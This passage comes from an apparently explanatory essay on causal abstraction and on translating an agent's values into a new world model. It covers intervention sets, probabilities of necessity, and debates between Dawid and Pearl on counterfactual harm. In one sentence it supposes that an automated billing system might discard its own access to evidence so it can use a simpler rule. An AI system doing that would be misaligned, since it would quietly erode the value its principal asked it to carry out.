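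The experiments produced such maps. One tested language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which represents the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the swaps gave the algorithm's answer every time in untrained models with random weights. The maps also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to do the task, though less accurately.

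An agent that replaces its world model with a neural network could have the same problem. If it searches the network for its old model using unrestricted maps, it may find a match regardless of what the network has learned, and the translated utility will then depend on the map rather than on the world.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data. In a smaller network trained to compare vectors, one algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent under every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map that was not flexible enough. When they trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, it did poorly. A small model with named variables also makes such tricks harder than a network with continuous internal states does. If τ may only add up two votes, it cannot contain a lookup table.

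The natural reply is to restrict the maps. The strictest option requires each variable to have its own neurons. A looser one allows linear maps, which can combine neurons only through weighted sums. In the largest language model tested, the success of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as it should if linear maps detect what the network has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself. Another option is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but they point out that an earlier debate about making this trade-off with simpler tools was never settled. They also think a map should have to work on inputs it was not fitted to.

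Méloux and colleagues require each coarse variable to have its own cluster. They also require the tests to intervene on several variables at once and to disturb the variables that the map leaves out. This last requirement matters when a variable acts only in unusual conditions. In one of their examples, the coarse model has a chain from X to M to Y and ignores two other variables. In the faulty version, Y also switches on whenever exactly one of the ignored variables is on. This happens only when somebody disturbs them, so the faulty version passes a test that leaves them alone.

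Méloux and colleagues compared over thirty measures on ten simulated systems, from gases to a microprocessor, and on six small cases designed to be misleading. Only measures with all three restrictions detected the fault in every small case. But the researchers built the maps by hand, so the benchmark does not test searches that construct their own maps. They also acknowledge that their restrictions reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

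Restricting the maps also makes the result depend on the modeller's choices again. Whether a map is linear depends on the coordinates we use to describe the network's state. If we re-encode a layer non-linearly and adjust the next layer to undo the change, the network behaves exactly as before, but a map that was linear may no longer be. The network's behaviour therefore cannot determine which maps count as simple. Requiring the map to work on new inputs is less arbitrary, because we can find that a bad map fails on them, though somebody still has to choose which inputs to hold back.

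### Natural latents that survive intervention

Two models can share a natural latent and still disagree about interventions, as the models of two barometers with and without a hidden wire did. Starting from a natural latent instead of a free search therefore does not guarantee a correct translation, even though the observed parts of the world reveal the latent and so fix its meaning. For the latent to remain natural under intervention, mediation and redundancy must hold after every allowed intervention. For it to translate, the old and new models must also agree on the observed parts after each intervention, which the two barometer models do not.

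The redundancy condition needs adjusting for interventions, because intervening on one part destroys the evidence in that part. If somebody pins the first barometer at low, its reading no longer depends on the pressure. We can therefore require only that the latent be recoverable from every part that the intervention leaves alone. Two barometers are then too few, because pinning one leaves only one that still tracks the pressure, but three are enough. Likewise, if Ben forges the gate log, the answer to "who opened the gate?" is still redundant only if it can be recovered from something besides the boot prints.

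We can then apply Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem separately after each intervention, which gives a function from the new model's hidden variable to the old one each time, but these functions may differ. Suppose the old variable is the air pressure and the new one is the reading that all the barometers share. If somebody turns every dial upside down, both variables still meet the theorem's conditions, but a high reading now means low pressure. We would have to translate a value about pressure one way before the change and the opposite way after it.

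A single translation does work if at least one observed part meets two further conditions. The same rule must recover the old variable from that part before and after the intervention, and the intervention must not change how the part depends on the new variable. Then any value of the new variable that occurs both before and after the intervention corresponds to the same readings of that part, and so to the same value of the old variable. Turning the dials violates the first condition.

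The interventions so far have set the observed parts or their instruments. Setting the latent itself raises a harder problem, because there may be several ways to do it. In Wentworth and Lorell's coin example, the latent is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first 1,000 flips, and the second 1,000 flips nearly always have the same majority. We could make heads the majority in the first batch by using a coin biased towards heads, which changes both batches, or by turning over some of the first batch's coins after they land, which leaves the second batch as it was. Because these two methods affect the second batch differently, "set the majority to heads" fails the commuting condition, just as "set the total to 1" did when Ana had the casting vote.

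## Which interventions count

The voting model had the abstractions it did because the allowed interventions set both votes or neither. Every interventional notion so far depends on a choice of which interventions to allow. The epsilon-transducer, for example, compares histories under the actions that a modeller has listed as inputs. A reduced model is therefore minimal only relative to a set of interventions, and a different set can give a different model.

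### Adding interventions can only split states

Two states are equivalent under a set of allowed interventions, which includes doing nothing, if they give the same probabilities for what follows under every intervention in the set. Equivalent states form a cell. When more interventions are added, any two states that are equivalent under the larger set are also equivalent under the smaller one, because the larger set contains it. Adding interventions can therefore split cells but never merge them.

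Khanzadeh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for whole models, and one of their constructions shows how much the size of the intervention set can matter. Suppose a field is flooded, three gates are open, and the dam may also be leaking. Shutting one or two gates leaves the field flooded whether or not the dam leaks, so a set limited to those interventions puts both cases in one cell. Shutting all three gates separates them, because the field then stays flooded only if the dam leaks. The same can happen with any number of causes, although a single verified fact, such as the result of a dam inspection, would distinguish the cases without shutting any gates.

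At one extreme, the set of interventions contains only doing nothing. States are then equivalent when they give the same probabilities for what happens if nobody interferes. This is the definition of a causal state, so the interventional notion is the same as the observational one in this case.

This ordering is compatible with the earlier result that observation often separates more than intervention. In the bars example, drawing an image replaced seeing one, whereas a set that includes both gives a partition at least as fine as either alone. When the hidden coin added 0.4, seeing merged the two kinds of single-bar image and drawing merged each of the four kinds with another, but together they separate all four.

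At the other extreme, the set contains every intervention that physics allows. Suppose two states of the flooded field differ only in the position of one water molecule. Somebody could in principle build an instrument that rings a bell if the molecule lies to the left of a line. The two states would then give different probabilities of the bell ringing, so they belong in different cells. A similar argument applies to almost any detail, so the reduction merges almost no states.

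Khanzadeh and colleagues show that if an experimenter can set every variable and see every result, any two models with different mechanisms predict different results for some experiment. The experimenter reveals the difference by setting a variable's causes to values at which the two models' rules for that variable differ, then observing the variable. Xia and Bareinboim (2024) reach a similar result in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, where they ask which values of a detailed model's variables a coarser model may safely merge. Without further knowledge of the detailed model, no merge is guaranteed to be safe, because for any two merged values they can construct a model in which those values have different effects.

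### From 1,120 maps to none

Very small sets cause the opposite problem, which Xia and Bareinboim show with a model of an alarm. An earthquake and smoke each occur independently with probability 1/2. The alarm should ring if either occurs, but half the time, at random, it does the reverse. The coarse model has only "disaster", with probability 3/4, and "alarm", with probability 1/2, and neither affects the other. The sensible map counts an earthquake or smoke as a disaster and leaves the alarm unchanged.

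If doing nothing is the only allowed intervention, an exact transformation needs to match just the probabilities of the four coarse states. Xia and Bareinboim point out that absurd maps then qualify, including one that follows no rule at all and one in which "disaster" stands for "there is no earthquake or the alarm is ringing" and "alarm" stands for smoke.

The detailed model has eight equally likely states, and the coarse states have probabilities 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. A map passes if it sends three, three, one and one detailed states to them, respectively, so 8!/(3! × 3!) = 1,120 maps pass. Each row of the table adds interventions to those in the rows above.

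| Allowed interventions, besides doing nothing | Maps that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 1,120 |
| Switch the alarm on or off | 32 |
| Set the earthquake and the smoke together | 8 |
| Cause an earthquake and leave the smoke to chance, or the reverse | 2 |
| Prevent an earthquake and leave the smoke to chance | 0 |

The map in which "alarm" stands for smoke is ruled out in the second row, because switching the real alarm off lowers the chance of that map's "disaster" to 1/2, and no intervention in the coarse model does that. The two maps left in the fourth row are the sensible one and its mirror image, in which "alarm" stands for silence.

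The intervention in the last row rules out the sensible map too. Preventing an earthquake leaves a 1/2 chance of smoke, so the chance of a disaster is 1/2, which again matches no coarse intervention. Xia and Bareinboim therefore leave this intervention out of the allowed set. An agent that cares what preventing only an earthquake would achieve must keep it, and so needs a finer model.

(The coarse model itself is also wrong, since disasters do affect the alarm. The random reversals hide this by keeping the alarm's chance of ringing at 1/2 whatever happens. A τ-abstraction would expose the error, because it compares the models under each background condition separately.)

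### Interventions with no definite effect

Preventing an earthquake has no counterpart in the coarse model. A coarse intervention can also have several counterparts in the detailed model, and these may have different effects. The standard example is total cholesterol, which includes LDL and HDL cholesterol. LDL raises the risk of heart disease, and in this example HDL lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 extra units of LDL add 2 percentage points to the risk and 10 extra units of HDL subtract 3. Raising the total by 20 units then adds 4 points if the increase is all LDL, subtracts 6 if it is all HDL, and subtracts 1 if it is half of each. Raising total cholesterol by 20 units therefore has no definite effect, and two trials that did so with different drugs could correctly reach opposite conclusions.

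Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition excludes such cases. It requires that any two detailed settings corresponding to the same coarse setting lead to the same coarse results in every background condition. Leaving aside differences that no counterfactual could reveal, the condition holds exactly when some coarse model matches the detailed one on every counterfactual that can be stated in the coarse variables. One of their examples replaces the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a meal with its calories. Nine grams of carbohydrate and four grams of fat each contain 36 calories, so the replacement is valid only if they affect body weight in the same way.

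Whether an intervention is ambiguous also depends on which outcomes the model keeps. "Open the gate" has the same effect on the water whether Ana or Ben opens it, but who should pay depends on which of them does.

### What makes a change an intervention

Only some ways of changing a variable show what that variable does. The philosopher James Woodward gives four conditions for a change to count as an intervention on X with respect to an outcome Y. In the reservoir example, X is the position of the gate, Y is the flood, and the change is a guard sliding a bar across the gate.

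1. The change causes X to take its value. The bar holds the gate shut.
2. The change overrides the usual causes of X. With the bar in place, the gate stays shut whatever Ana and Ben do.
3. The change affects Y only through X. A guard who barred the gate and also pumped the field dry would break this condition.
4. The change is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route other than X. A guard who barred the gate only in dry weather would break this condition, because rain can flood the field too.

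The conditions don't explicitly require a person, so a landslide that jams the gate could count as an intervention, although philosophers dispute whether the concept tacitly depends on an agent.

Whether a change meets the four conditions depends on which variables the model includes. For example, if a model includes LDL and HDL as separate causes of heart disease, a drug that raises total cholesterol affects the heart through LDL and HDL, not through their sum, so it is not an intervention on the total. If the model includes only the total, the same drug can meet all four conditions, and so can another drug with the opposite effect on heart disease.

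A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant value, overriding its usual causes. A soft intervention gives the variable a new rule, which may still depend on those causes. Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2022) extend τ-abstraction to soft interventions in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*. They require that the new rule introduce no new causes, and they treat a hard intervention as the special case in which the rule is a constant. Their motivating example is increasing the weights in a neural network, which changes how the network computes its internal values without fixing them.

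Soft interventions can reveal differences that some hard ones miss. Suppose Ben opens the gate only if both the foreman and the miller call. In one state the miller has called, in another nobody has, and the calls have no other effect. In both states, the field stays dry if nobody intervenes or if somebody bars the gate, and it floods if somebody forces the gate open. But if somebody persuades Ben that one call is enough, the field floods only in the state where the miller has called.

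Whether an intervention is hard or soft can depend on the model. Massidda and colleagues describe a detailed model that multiplies two whole numbers and a coarse model that tracks only whether each number is even. Doubling the second number is a soft intervention in the detailed model, since the number's new value still depends on its old one. In the coarse model it is a hard intervention, because it makes the second number even regardless of what it was before.

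Soft interventions can also have more than one translation. Suppose the two numbers are never both odd, and somebody replaces their product with their sum. In the coarse model, the new rule could be "the result is even only when both numbers are even or both are odd" or "the result is even only when both numbers are even". These rules differ only when both numbers are odd, which never happens. Massidda and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the models to agree on all combinations, including those that never occur. A value about how Ben makes decisions needs the same care, because two descriptions of his rule may differ only in situations he has never faced.

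### Four rules for the reservoir

Suppose the farmer who owns the field wants whoever opened the gate to pay, but only if the field would have stayed dry if somebody had kept that person away. A computer system sends the bills for her. Both the farmer and the system can read the gate log, but only the system can order a laboratory test of skin cells on the lever. Neither can keep Ana or Ben from the gate, and nobody else will read the log or test the lever.

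The rule for choosing interventions could allow the farmer's own actions, the system's actions, every intervention that meets Woodward's conditions, or the interventions that appear in the value itself (keeping Ana away and keeping Ben away). The table shows whether each of these four rules separates two states that differ in only one respect.

| Difference between the two states | Farmer's actions | System's actions | All that meet Woodward's conditions | Interventions in the value |
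|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is about to open the gate; Ben would or would not open it in her place | Merged | Merged | Separate | Separate |
| Ana or Ben has opened it; the log names the person | Separate | Separate | Separate | Merged |
| Ana or Ben has opened it; only skin cells show who | Merged | Separate | Separate | Merged |
| One water molecule lies further to the left | Merged | Merged | Separate | Merged |

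If only the farmer's own actions count as interventions, she can check every distinction the model keeps. But she cannot find out by acting whether Ben would have taken Ana's place, and her value depends on that. The set of interventions also changes as she gains abilities. If she can ask the system to order the laboratory test, the test arguably becomes one of her own actions, and her set may grow to match the system's.

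If the interventions that count are the system's own actions, the reduced model is the epsilon-transducer of its interface, which keeps everything the system could still find out. The set of actions changes with every upgrade. A new test can only split cells, so adding actions never removes a value the system could already express. Losing actions is more dangerous because it can merge cells. If the system loses access to both the log and the laboratory, the model no longer distinguishes Ana's flood from Ben's. A system that preferred a simpler billing rule could give up that access itself.

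Restricting the set of allowed interventions may also make the reduction harder to compute. For models whose variables are all true or false and have at most two direct causes each, Khanzadeh and colleagues show that a computer can quickly decide whether any intervention separates two models if interventions may set every variable. If interventions may set only the variables that have no causes within the model, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

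Allowing every intervention that meets Woodward's conditions keeps all the facts that the farmer's value needs, and the set of allowed interventions does not depend on what anyone can do. But this rule also keeps the water molecule, so it barely reduces the model. The set also changes when the agent adopts a new model, because the conditions apply to a list of variables and the new model has a different list, which is why translation was needed in the first place.

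The farmer's value involves a much smaller set of interventions, which stays the same however capable the system becomes. A model reduced using this set keeps the fact of whether Ben would have taken Ana's place and leaves out the molecule. But after the flood, keeping Ana from the gate that evening makes no difference, so the model merges the states in which Ana opened it with those in which Ben did. It also drops the log, which is the system's evidence about whom to bill.

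Combining the interventions in the value with the system's actions works better than using either set alone. By the refinement argument, the combined partition is at least as fine as each separate one, so it separates the first three pairs in the table. The interventions from the value also stay fixed as the system's abilities grow. But the combination still merges the last pair and, like the transducer, fails once every trace of who opened the gate is gone.

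Woodward's conditions still help decide what counts as carrying out an intervention. Locking the gate keeps Ana away, but it also stops Ben, so it affects the flood by a route that does not pass through Ana. Treating this as an intervention on Ana would wrongly suggest that the field floods only because of her. Stopping Ana on the path avoids this problem if Ben doesn't know she was stopped or reacts only to her absence.

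Some values don't give a clear list of interventions. "The field should stay dry" mentions none, so it adds no interventions beyond doing nothing. "People should bear the consequences of what they do" covers every action anyone might take, including actions nobody has invented yet, so its set of interventions grows as people become able to do more.

### Whether the choice already contains the values

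Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as those "that we care about for some reason or other", such as the ones under our control, and say that which differences between models are inessential is partly "in the eye of the beholder". One objection is that the reduced model was supposed to depend only on the world's behaviour. If the values determine which interventions count, and those interventions determine which states merge, then the choice of target already contains part of the answer.

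One reply is that the agent doesn't need the translated value to choose the set. It can get "keep Ana away" and "keep Ben away" from the value as stated in its old model, before it looks at the new one. Kinney and Watson's pragmatic partition, by contrast, required utilities on the new model. The set also contains much less information than the value. A neighbour who welcomes the water may want to reward whoever opened the gate, with the same proviso about keeping that person away. The farmer and the neighbour disagree about what should happen, but their values involve the same interventions, so they can share a reduced model. Once they have fixed the set, the world's behaviour determines the coarsest partition.

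This answers the circularity objection, but the target still depends on the set. It also leaves a smaller translation problem. To compare states of the new model under "keep Ana away", the agent must find that intervention in the new model, where it may correspond to a vast number of particle movements. Translating two interventions should be easier than translating a utility for every state, but a mistake would affect the entire partition.

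Xia and Bareinboim don't need a separate list of allowed interventions because they first group the detailed variables into clusters, one for each coarse variable, and decide which of their values to merge. The allowed interventions are then those that set whole clusters, and each has an obvious coarse counterpart. But somebody must choose the clusters, and if one cluster contains both Ana's hand and Ben's hand, the coarse model can't show what keeping Ana away would do.

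An agent that is unsure which interventions to include has a reason to include too many. An unnecessary intervention makes the model larger, but a missing one can merge states that the agent must distinguish to apply the value. However, models that fit the same observations may predict different results for each added intervention. The agent must then run more experiments, or rely on more assumptions, to learn which of the finer states it is in and how they behave.

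## What would have happened otherwise: facts that interventions leave open

Two models can predict the same result for every intervention and still differ on whether an act made a difference on a particular occasion, so more experiments do not always settle that question.

Suppose a lever beside the reservoir leads into a sealed casing that holds a valve. Each evening the valve settles open or shut with equal chance, whatever happened the day before. In the loose-lever model, the lever does nothing, and the field floods if the valve settles open. In the reversing model, pulling the lever moves the valve to its other position, so the field floods if the valve settled open or somebody pulled the lever, but not both (an exclusive-or). Ana pulls the lever on half of all evenings, at random, so the four rows of the table are equally likely.

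| Valve settles | Ana | Loose-lever model | Reversing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Leaves the lever | Flood | Flood |
| Open | Pulls it | Flood | Dry |
| Shut | Leaves the lever | Dry | Dry |
| Shut | Pulls it | Dry | Flood |

In both models, the field floods half the time whether somebody makes Ana pull the lever or keeps her from pulling it. If nobody interferes, each of the four combinations of lever (pulled or not) and field (flooded or not) occurs on a quarter of evenings. Pumping the field dry does not affect the lever in either model. So we can't tell the models apart by intervening on the lever or the field.

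Suppose Ana pulled the lever last night and the field flooded. In the loose-lever model, the valve must have settled open, so the field would have flooded even if she hadn't pulled the lever. In the reversing model, the valve must have settled shut, so the field would have stayed dry if she hadn't pulled it. The probability that her act made the difference is 0 in the loose-lever model and 1 in the reversing model.

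A reduced model built from interventional probabilities loses this fact, because both models have the same single-state epsilon-transducer. The loss can also happen within one world. Suppose a clutch in the casing randomly connects the lever on some evenings and not on others. The farmer wants Ana to pay only if the field would have stayed dry without her, so billing her is worth 1 if the clutch was engaged and 0 if it wasn't. But the two cases have the same interventional probabilities, so they share a cell, and the farmer's value does not factor through the partition. Adding "keep Ana away" to the allowed interventions helped when the question was whether Ben would take her place, but it doesn't separate these cases, because keeping her away gives a flood half the time in either one.

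### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study how much data can reveal about such cases. Write x for the act and x′ for its absence, y for the outcome and y′ for its absence. The probability of necessity is

PN = P(y′ would have occurred under x′ | x and y in fact occurred).

The 0.9 in the earlier table of the reservoir gate was a probability of necessity.

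Let P(y_x′) be the probability of the outcome when somebody prevents the act, and P(y′_x′) the probability that the outcome then fails to occur. Tian and Pearl prove that

max{0, [P(y) − P(y_x′)] / P(x, y)} ≤ PN ≤ min{1, [P(y′_x′) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y)},

and that nobody can improve these bounds without further assumptions. For the lever, the lower bound is (1/2 − 1/2) / (1/4) = 0 and the upper bound is (1/2 − 1/4) / (1/4) = 1. Complete knowledge of what happens with and without intervention therefore says nothing at all about whether Ana's pull was necessary for last night's flood.

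A little bookkeeping explains why. Compare how often the field floods now with how often it would flood if somebody always kept Ana away. The difference equals the floods she causes minus the floods she prevents. If r is the probability that she pulls the lever and thereby prevents a flood, then

PN = [P(y) − P(y_x′) + r] / P(x, y).

We can get every term in this formula from data except r. In the loose-lever model, she prevents no floods, so r is 0. In the reversing model, she prevents a flood on a quarter of evenings and causes one on another quarter, and these effects cancel out in every experiment.

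The bounds can also be very informative. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a patient who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die if doctors give them the drug and 14 in 1,000 if doctors withhold it, which looks like a small effect. Among patients who choose for themselves, half take the drug. Of those who take it, 2 in 1,000 die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who decline it. The formula gives a lower bound of (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1, so, sampling error aside, the drug was certainly necessary for the death.

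The reason is that the patients who decline the drug and die make up 14 in 1,000 of all patients, as many as would die if nobody took it. They are therefore all the patients who would die without the drug, so everyone who took it and died would have lived without it. Tian and Pearl made up the figures, but the example matters for choosing a reduced model. Trial results alone do not limit PN without an assumption about how patients choose. A model that treats the drug only as an input, as an epsilon-transducer would, does not record who chooses it and so loses the evidence needed to determine PN here.

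### When experiments settle the matter

If nothing happens by chance, interventional facts determine the counterfactual ones, because each intervention has only one possible result. The result of keeping Ana away is then what would have happened without her. For the lever, this suggests opening the casing and adding the valve and the clutch to the model as variables. Once the agent knows where the valve settled and whether the clutch was engaged, it can read the answer from the table. This works only if the agent looked inside on the evening in question and the remaining mechanism is deterministic. It also makes the model larger, when the aim was to reduce it.

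A weaker condition is monotonicity, which in Tian and Pearl's sense means that the act never prevents the outcome. Then r is 0, and the lower bound is the exact value of PN. The reservoir example had definite answers because an open gate always floods the field, so opening it can't prevent a flood. If Ana and Ben act independently, PN is (0.19 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 0.9, and if both come whenever the foreman calls, it is (0.1 − 0.1) / 0.1 = 0.

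Data can refute monotonicity. For example, monotonicity is false if the outcome is less common when everyone is free to act than when somebody prevents the act. But the reversing lever passes this test even though pulling it prevents as many floods as it causes, because the field floods half the time either way. Anyone who assumes monotonicity because the lever passed will wrongly conclude that Ana never affected whether the field flooded, when in fact she did every time.

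*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* looks for conditions that settle every counterfactual at once. It notes that a known causal graph without hidden common causes is enough to answer all questions about interventions but not all counterfactual ones. Among the models it considers are bijective ones, in which a variable's value reveals its background term once its causes are fixed. Both lever models have this property, because anyone who knows what Ana did and whether the field flooded can work out where the valve settled. This still leaves open how outcomes under one action match outcomes under the other. If the field floods under one action, it would also have flooded under the other with the loose lever, but would have stayed dry with the reversing lever. The paper therefore adds conditions on this matching, which it calls counterfactual transport.

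Another of its conditions is a different kind of monotonicity, between a variable and its own background term. Roughly, a higher background value must push the variable in the same direction whatever values its other causes take. If this holds for flood depth, a flood at the 70th percentile of depth with the gate open corresponds to one at the 70th percentile with it shut, so the agent can infer how deep the flood would have been. Assuming this condition rules out the reversing model, in which opening the valve causes a flood when Ana leaves the reversing lever alone and prevents one when she pulls it. Partial causal knowledge can still help, even if it doesn't fully determine what would have happened. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that each further piece of causal structure rules out some counterfactual distributions and can tighten the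 bounds.

Ibeling and Icard show that complete collapse, where interventional facts determine every counterfactual, happens only in special cases. Their construction slightly changes a model's counterfactuals without changing any interventional probability. In the loose-lever model, the field floods whatever Ana does on half of evenings and stays dry whatever she does on the other half. The construction takes a share ε of all evenings from each half. On one of these shares, the field now floods only if she pulls the lever, and on the other, only if she leaves it alone. The field still floods half the time under every intervention, but PN rises from 0 to 2ε. At ε = 1/2 the result is the reversing model, and smaller values give every PN in between.

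They prove that some such change is possible unless the experimental results belong to a *meager* set. Any results in this set are arbitrarily close to results outside it, for which experiments do not settle the counterfactuals. A hypothesis is verifiable if some series of tests accepts it with probability approaching 1 when it is true, while keeping the chance of wrongly accepting it below a fixed bound. Even a learner that could take a fresh sample from every conceivable experiment at each step could not verify any hypothesis strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual conclusions from observation and experiment. This remains true if the learner knows the order in which events occur.

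However, the theorem concerns exact answers, and an approximate one may be enough to settle a bill. Suppose that with a better-made lever, the field floods 99 per cent of the time when somebody pulls it and 1 per cent when nobody does, and that pulling and flooding have no hidden common cause. PN then lies between about 0.99 and 1. Experiments don't determine it exactly, but the remaining uncertainty is too small to matter in court. The problem is severe where chance plays a large part, as it does in medicine and much of social life.

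### Whether such facts have any content

If no experiment can distinguish the loose lever from the reversing one, perhaps there is no fact for a reduced model to lose. The statistician Philip Dawid gives the best-known argument in this direction in *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000). He points out that nobody can observe what would have happened under an action not taken, or check a model's assumptions about it, even though the model's conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

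Dawid distinguishes the effects of causes from the causes of effects. Whether aspirin will help my headache is a question about the effects of causes. He considers counterfactuals unnecessary and potentially misleading for such questions, and recommends ordinary Bayesian decision analysis instead. Whether my headache went away *because* I took aspirin is a question about the causes of effects. He allows that counterfactuals are relevant to questions of this kind, but warns that the answer may remain ambiguous even with unlimited data.

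Questions about effects and questions about causes are easy to confuse, and Bayes' theorem does not turn an answer to the first into an answer to the second. It gives the probability that Ana pulled the lever given that the field flooded, which is one half in both models, but not the probability that pulling it made a difference to the flooding. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) notes that one might expect the theorem to answer the question about causes, as Laplace did.

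Dawid also defends a principle he calls Jeffreys's Law, under which mathematically distinct models that observation cannot distinguish should lead to the same inferences. Applied strictly to the lever, it rules out both 0 and 1 as the probability that Ana made the difference. An agent that always followed this principle would drop the question, and would then need only an interventional target. Dawid does not go that far, since he still allows questions about causes of effects.

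Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replies that the question about the past headache is testable. He interprets it as a prediction about the next headache of someone whom aspirin seemed to help before. Researchers could give people aspirin repeatedly and check whether those with one good experience benefit more often than average. The test assumes that whatever makes a person respond to aspirin stays the same between headaches.

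If that assumption held for the lever example, so that the valve stayed in one position for two evenings, Ana could pull the lever on the first evening and leave it alone on the second. The field would do the same thing both times under the loose-lever model and opposite things under the reversing model. The epsilon-transducer would then have separate states for the two valve positions, because they would affect what happens next. But the valve in the example settles afresh every evening, so Ana can't run this test. Tian and Pearl say that the assumption of constancy is reasonable for a patient's genes, less reasonable for an economy, and false in quantum mechanics.

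Pearl also argues, against Dawid, that if conclusions about counterfactuals have no practical consequences, their unchecked assumptions do no harm. If they do have consequences, we can test the assumptions by checking whether the resulting decisions are correct. The bill to Ana seems to be an exception. She loses money, but nothing that happens afterwards reveals whether she deserved to. An agent that values the counterfactual itself, and not some later result that depends on it, can have a practical stake in something it cannot test.

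We can also answer the question without choosing between the two models. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that if a mechanism is truly random, we can't infer anything from what happened under one input about what would have happened under another. To find out what a language model might have replied to a different prompt, we can run it on that prompt. The computer's random number generator is deterministic, so we could instead replay the same random numbers. But different methods of turning those numbers into words can give the same probabilities for every prompt and still give different answers about what the model would have said. These methods are real counterparts of the two levers. Some researchers choose a method that favours counterfactual replies close to the actual one. Beckers regards this choice as useful for some purposes, but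 as an added preference.

If the lever is chancy in this sense, the probability that the field would have stayed dry without Ana is 1/2, and an interventional model gives this probability. Rerunning the transducer with fresh random outcomes is then the right way to answer the question. This holds only if there is no hidden valve. If there is one, 1/2 is an average over cases in which the field would have stayed dry without her and cases in which it would have got wet anyway.

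### Harm and blame

People who judge blame have reason to keep counterfactuals. The but-for rule in civil courts, for example, concerns one defendant's act and one injury. Suppose a doctor gives 1,000 patients a drug with the same structure as the lever, and half of them would die without it. If the drug does nothing, those 500 die. If it reverses every patient's fate, the 500 who would have lived die instead. The death toll is the same and no experiment can distinguish the two cases, but the doctor killed people only in the second.

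A dispute in medicine concerns how much weight this should have. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) summarises Mueller and Pearl's proposal that doctors consider a treatment's probability of benefit and its probability of harm separately. Experiments measure the average effect, which is the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm. Suppose 60 per cent of patients recover with treatment and 50 per cent without. Treatment might then help 10 per cent and harm nobody, or help 50 per cent and harm 40. A doctor who counts each harm as two lost recoveries, on top of the harmed patient's own, should treat only if the probability of harm is below 5 per cent, but can't tell from the trial whether it is.

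Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". Under the standard rule, the doctor treats whenever the average effect is positive. If a cautious doctor instead withholds the treatment in the example, 100 fewer patients in every 1,000 recover. Sarvet and Stensrud's *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) makes the same point about deaths and questions whether counterfactual harm matches medical ethics and legal practice. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud argue that the choice of approach matters less than it appears to. They define harm once by patients' unmeasurable response types and once by experimental results alone, and claim that the two analyses always agree about whether there is harm. In their view, people on either side will make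 equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings.

These arguments are strongest for decisions about future patients, where a policy that lets more people die needs a very good defence. They don't show that the question about a past patient is meaningless. Dawid himself continued to treat it as a separate problem, for example in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021), written with Monica Musio.

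A middle position bases blame on the risk that an act imposes, which is the interventional probability of the outcome if the person acts minus its interventional probability if the person doesn't. Pulling either lever imposes no risk, so Ana owes nothing in either model. This position has something of a precedent in court, where a relative risk (RR) above 2 has often been accepted as grounds for responsibility. RR is the probability of the outcome with the act divided by its probability without the act. If no hidden cause influences both the act and the outcome, Tian and Pearl's lower bound on PN becomes 1 − 1/RR, so PN is above one half when RR is above 2. Risk is therefore conservative evidence of necessity, but it misses every flood that Ana causes with the reversing lever.

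Charging for risk can produce the same total payments as charging for harm. Suppose a worn lever floods the field on one pull in ten, the field never floods otherwise, and each flood does 1,000 pounds of damage. Charging 100 pounds for every pull raises as much on average as charging 1,000 pounds for every flood. An agent can also send the bill as soon as somebody pulls the lever, before any record of the pull disappears, and doesn't need to remember whether the field flooded. But nine in ten people who pull the lever then pay for damage that never happened, and the tenth pays for only a tenth of the damage they caused.

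How much an action raises a risk also depends on what information we take into account. In a world where the foreman's calls bring both Ana and Ben to the gate, making Ana open it on an arbitrary day raises the chance of a flood from 0.1 to 1. On a day when the foreman has called, it doesn't change the chance, because Ben will open the gate anyway. Somebody must choose whether to measure the risk by what Ana knew, what she could have found out, or everything that was true at the time, because the world's behaviour does not determine which to use.

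The farmer asked for a bill that depends on what would have happened to her field that night. An agent that has to translate her value could base the bill on risk instead, which an interventional target can express. But this would change her value, and the fact that the reduction preserves the new value is no evidence that she would accept it.

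## Who caused it: actual causation, responsibility and blame

When the foreman's call brings both Ana and Ben to the gate, neither counts as a cause of the flood under the but-for test, because either of them alone would have flooded the field. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

The but-for test fails even more clearly in cases of preemption. Suppose the reservoir has two gates, Ana's and Ben's, each with its own ditch to the field, and Ana's ditch is shorter. Both open their gates. Ana's water floods the field, and a float then closes the end of Ben's ditch, so his water runs off into the river. If Ana had kept her gate shut, Ben's water would have flooded the field a few minutes later. By the but-for test, Ana therefore did not cause the flood, although all the water in the field came through her gate. In the usual example in the literature, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks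 at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise.

### What the coarse equation leaves out

Let A be 1 if Ana opens her gate, B be 1 if Ben opens his, and F be 1 if the field floods. The coarse equation sets F to 1 if A or B is 1. Now suppose the ditches are equally long and have no float, so both streams reach the field together. The equation is the same, and A, B and F are all still 1. Ana and Ben play identical roles in this model, so no definition that uses only the model can pick out Ana alone as a cause in the first case and both of them in the second.

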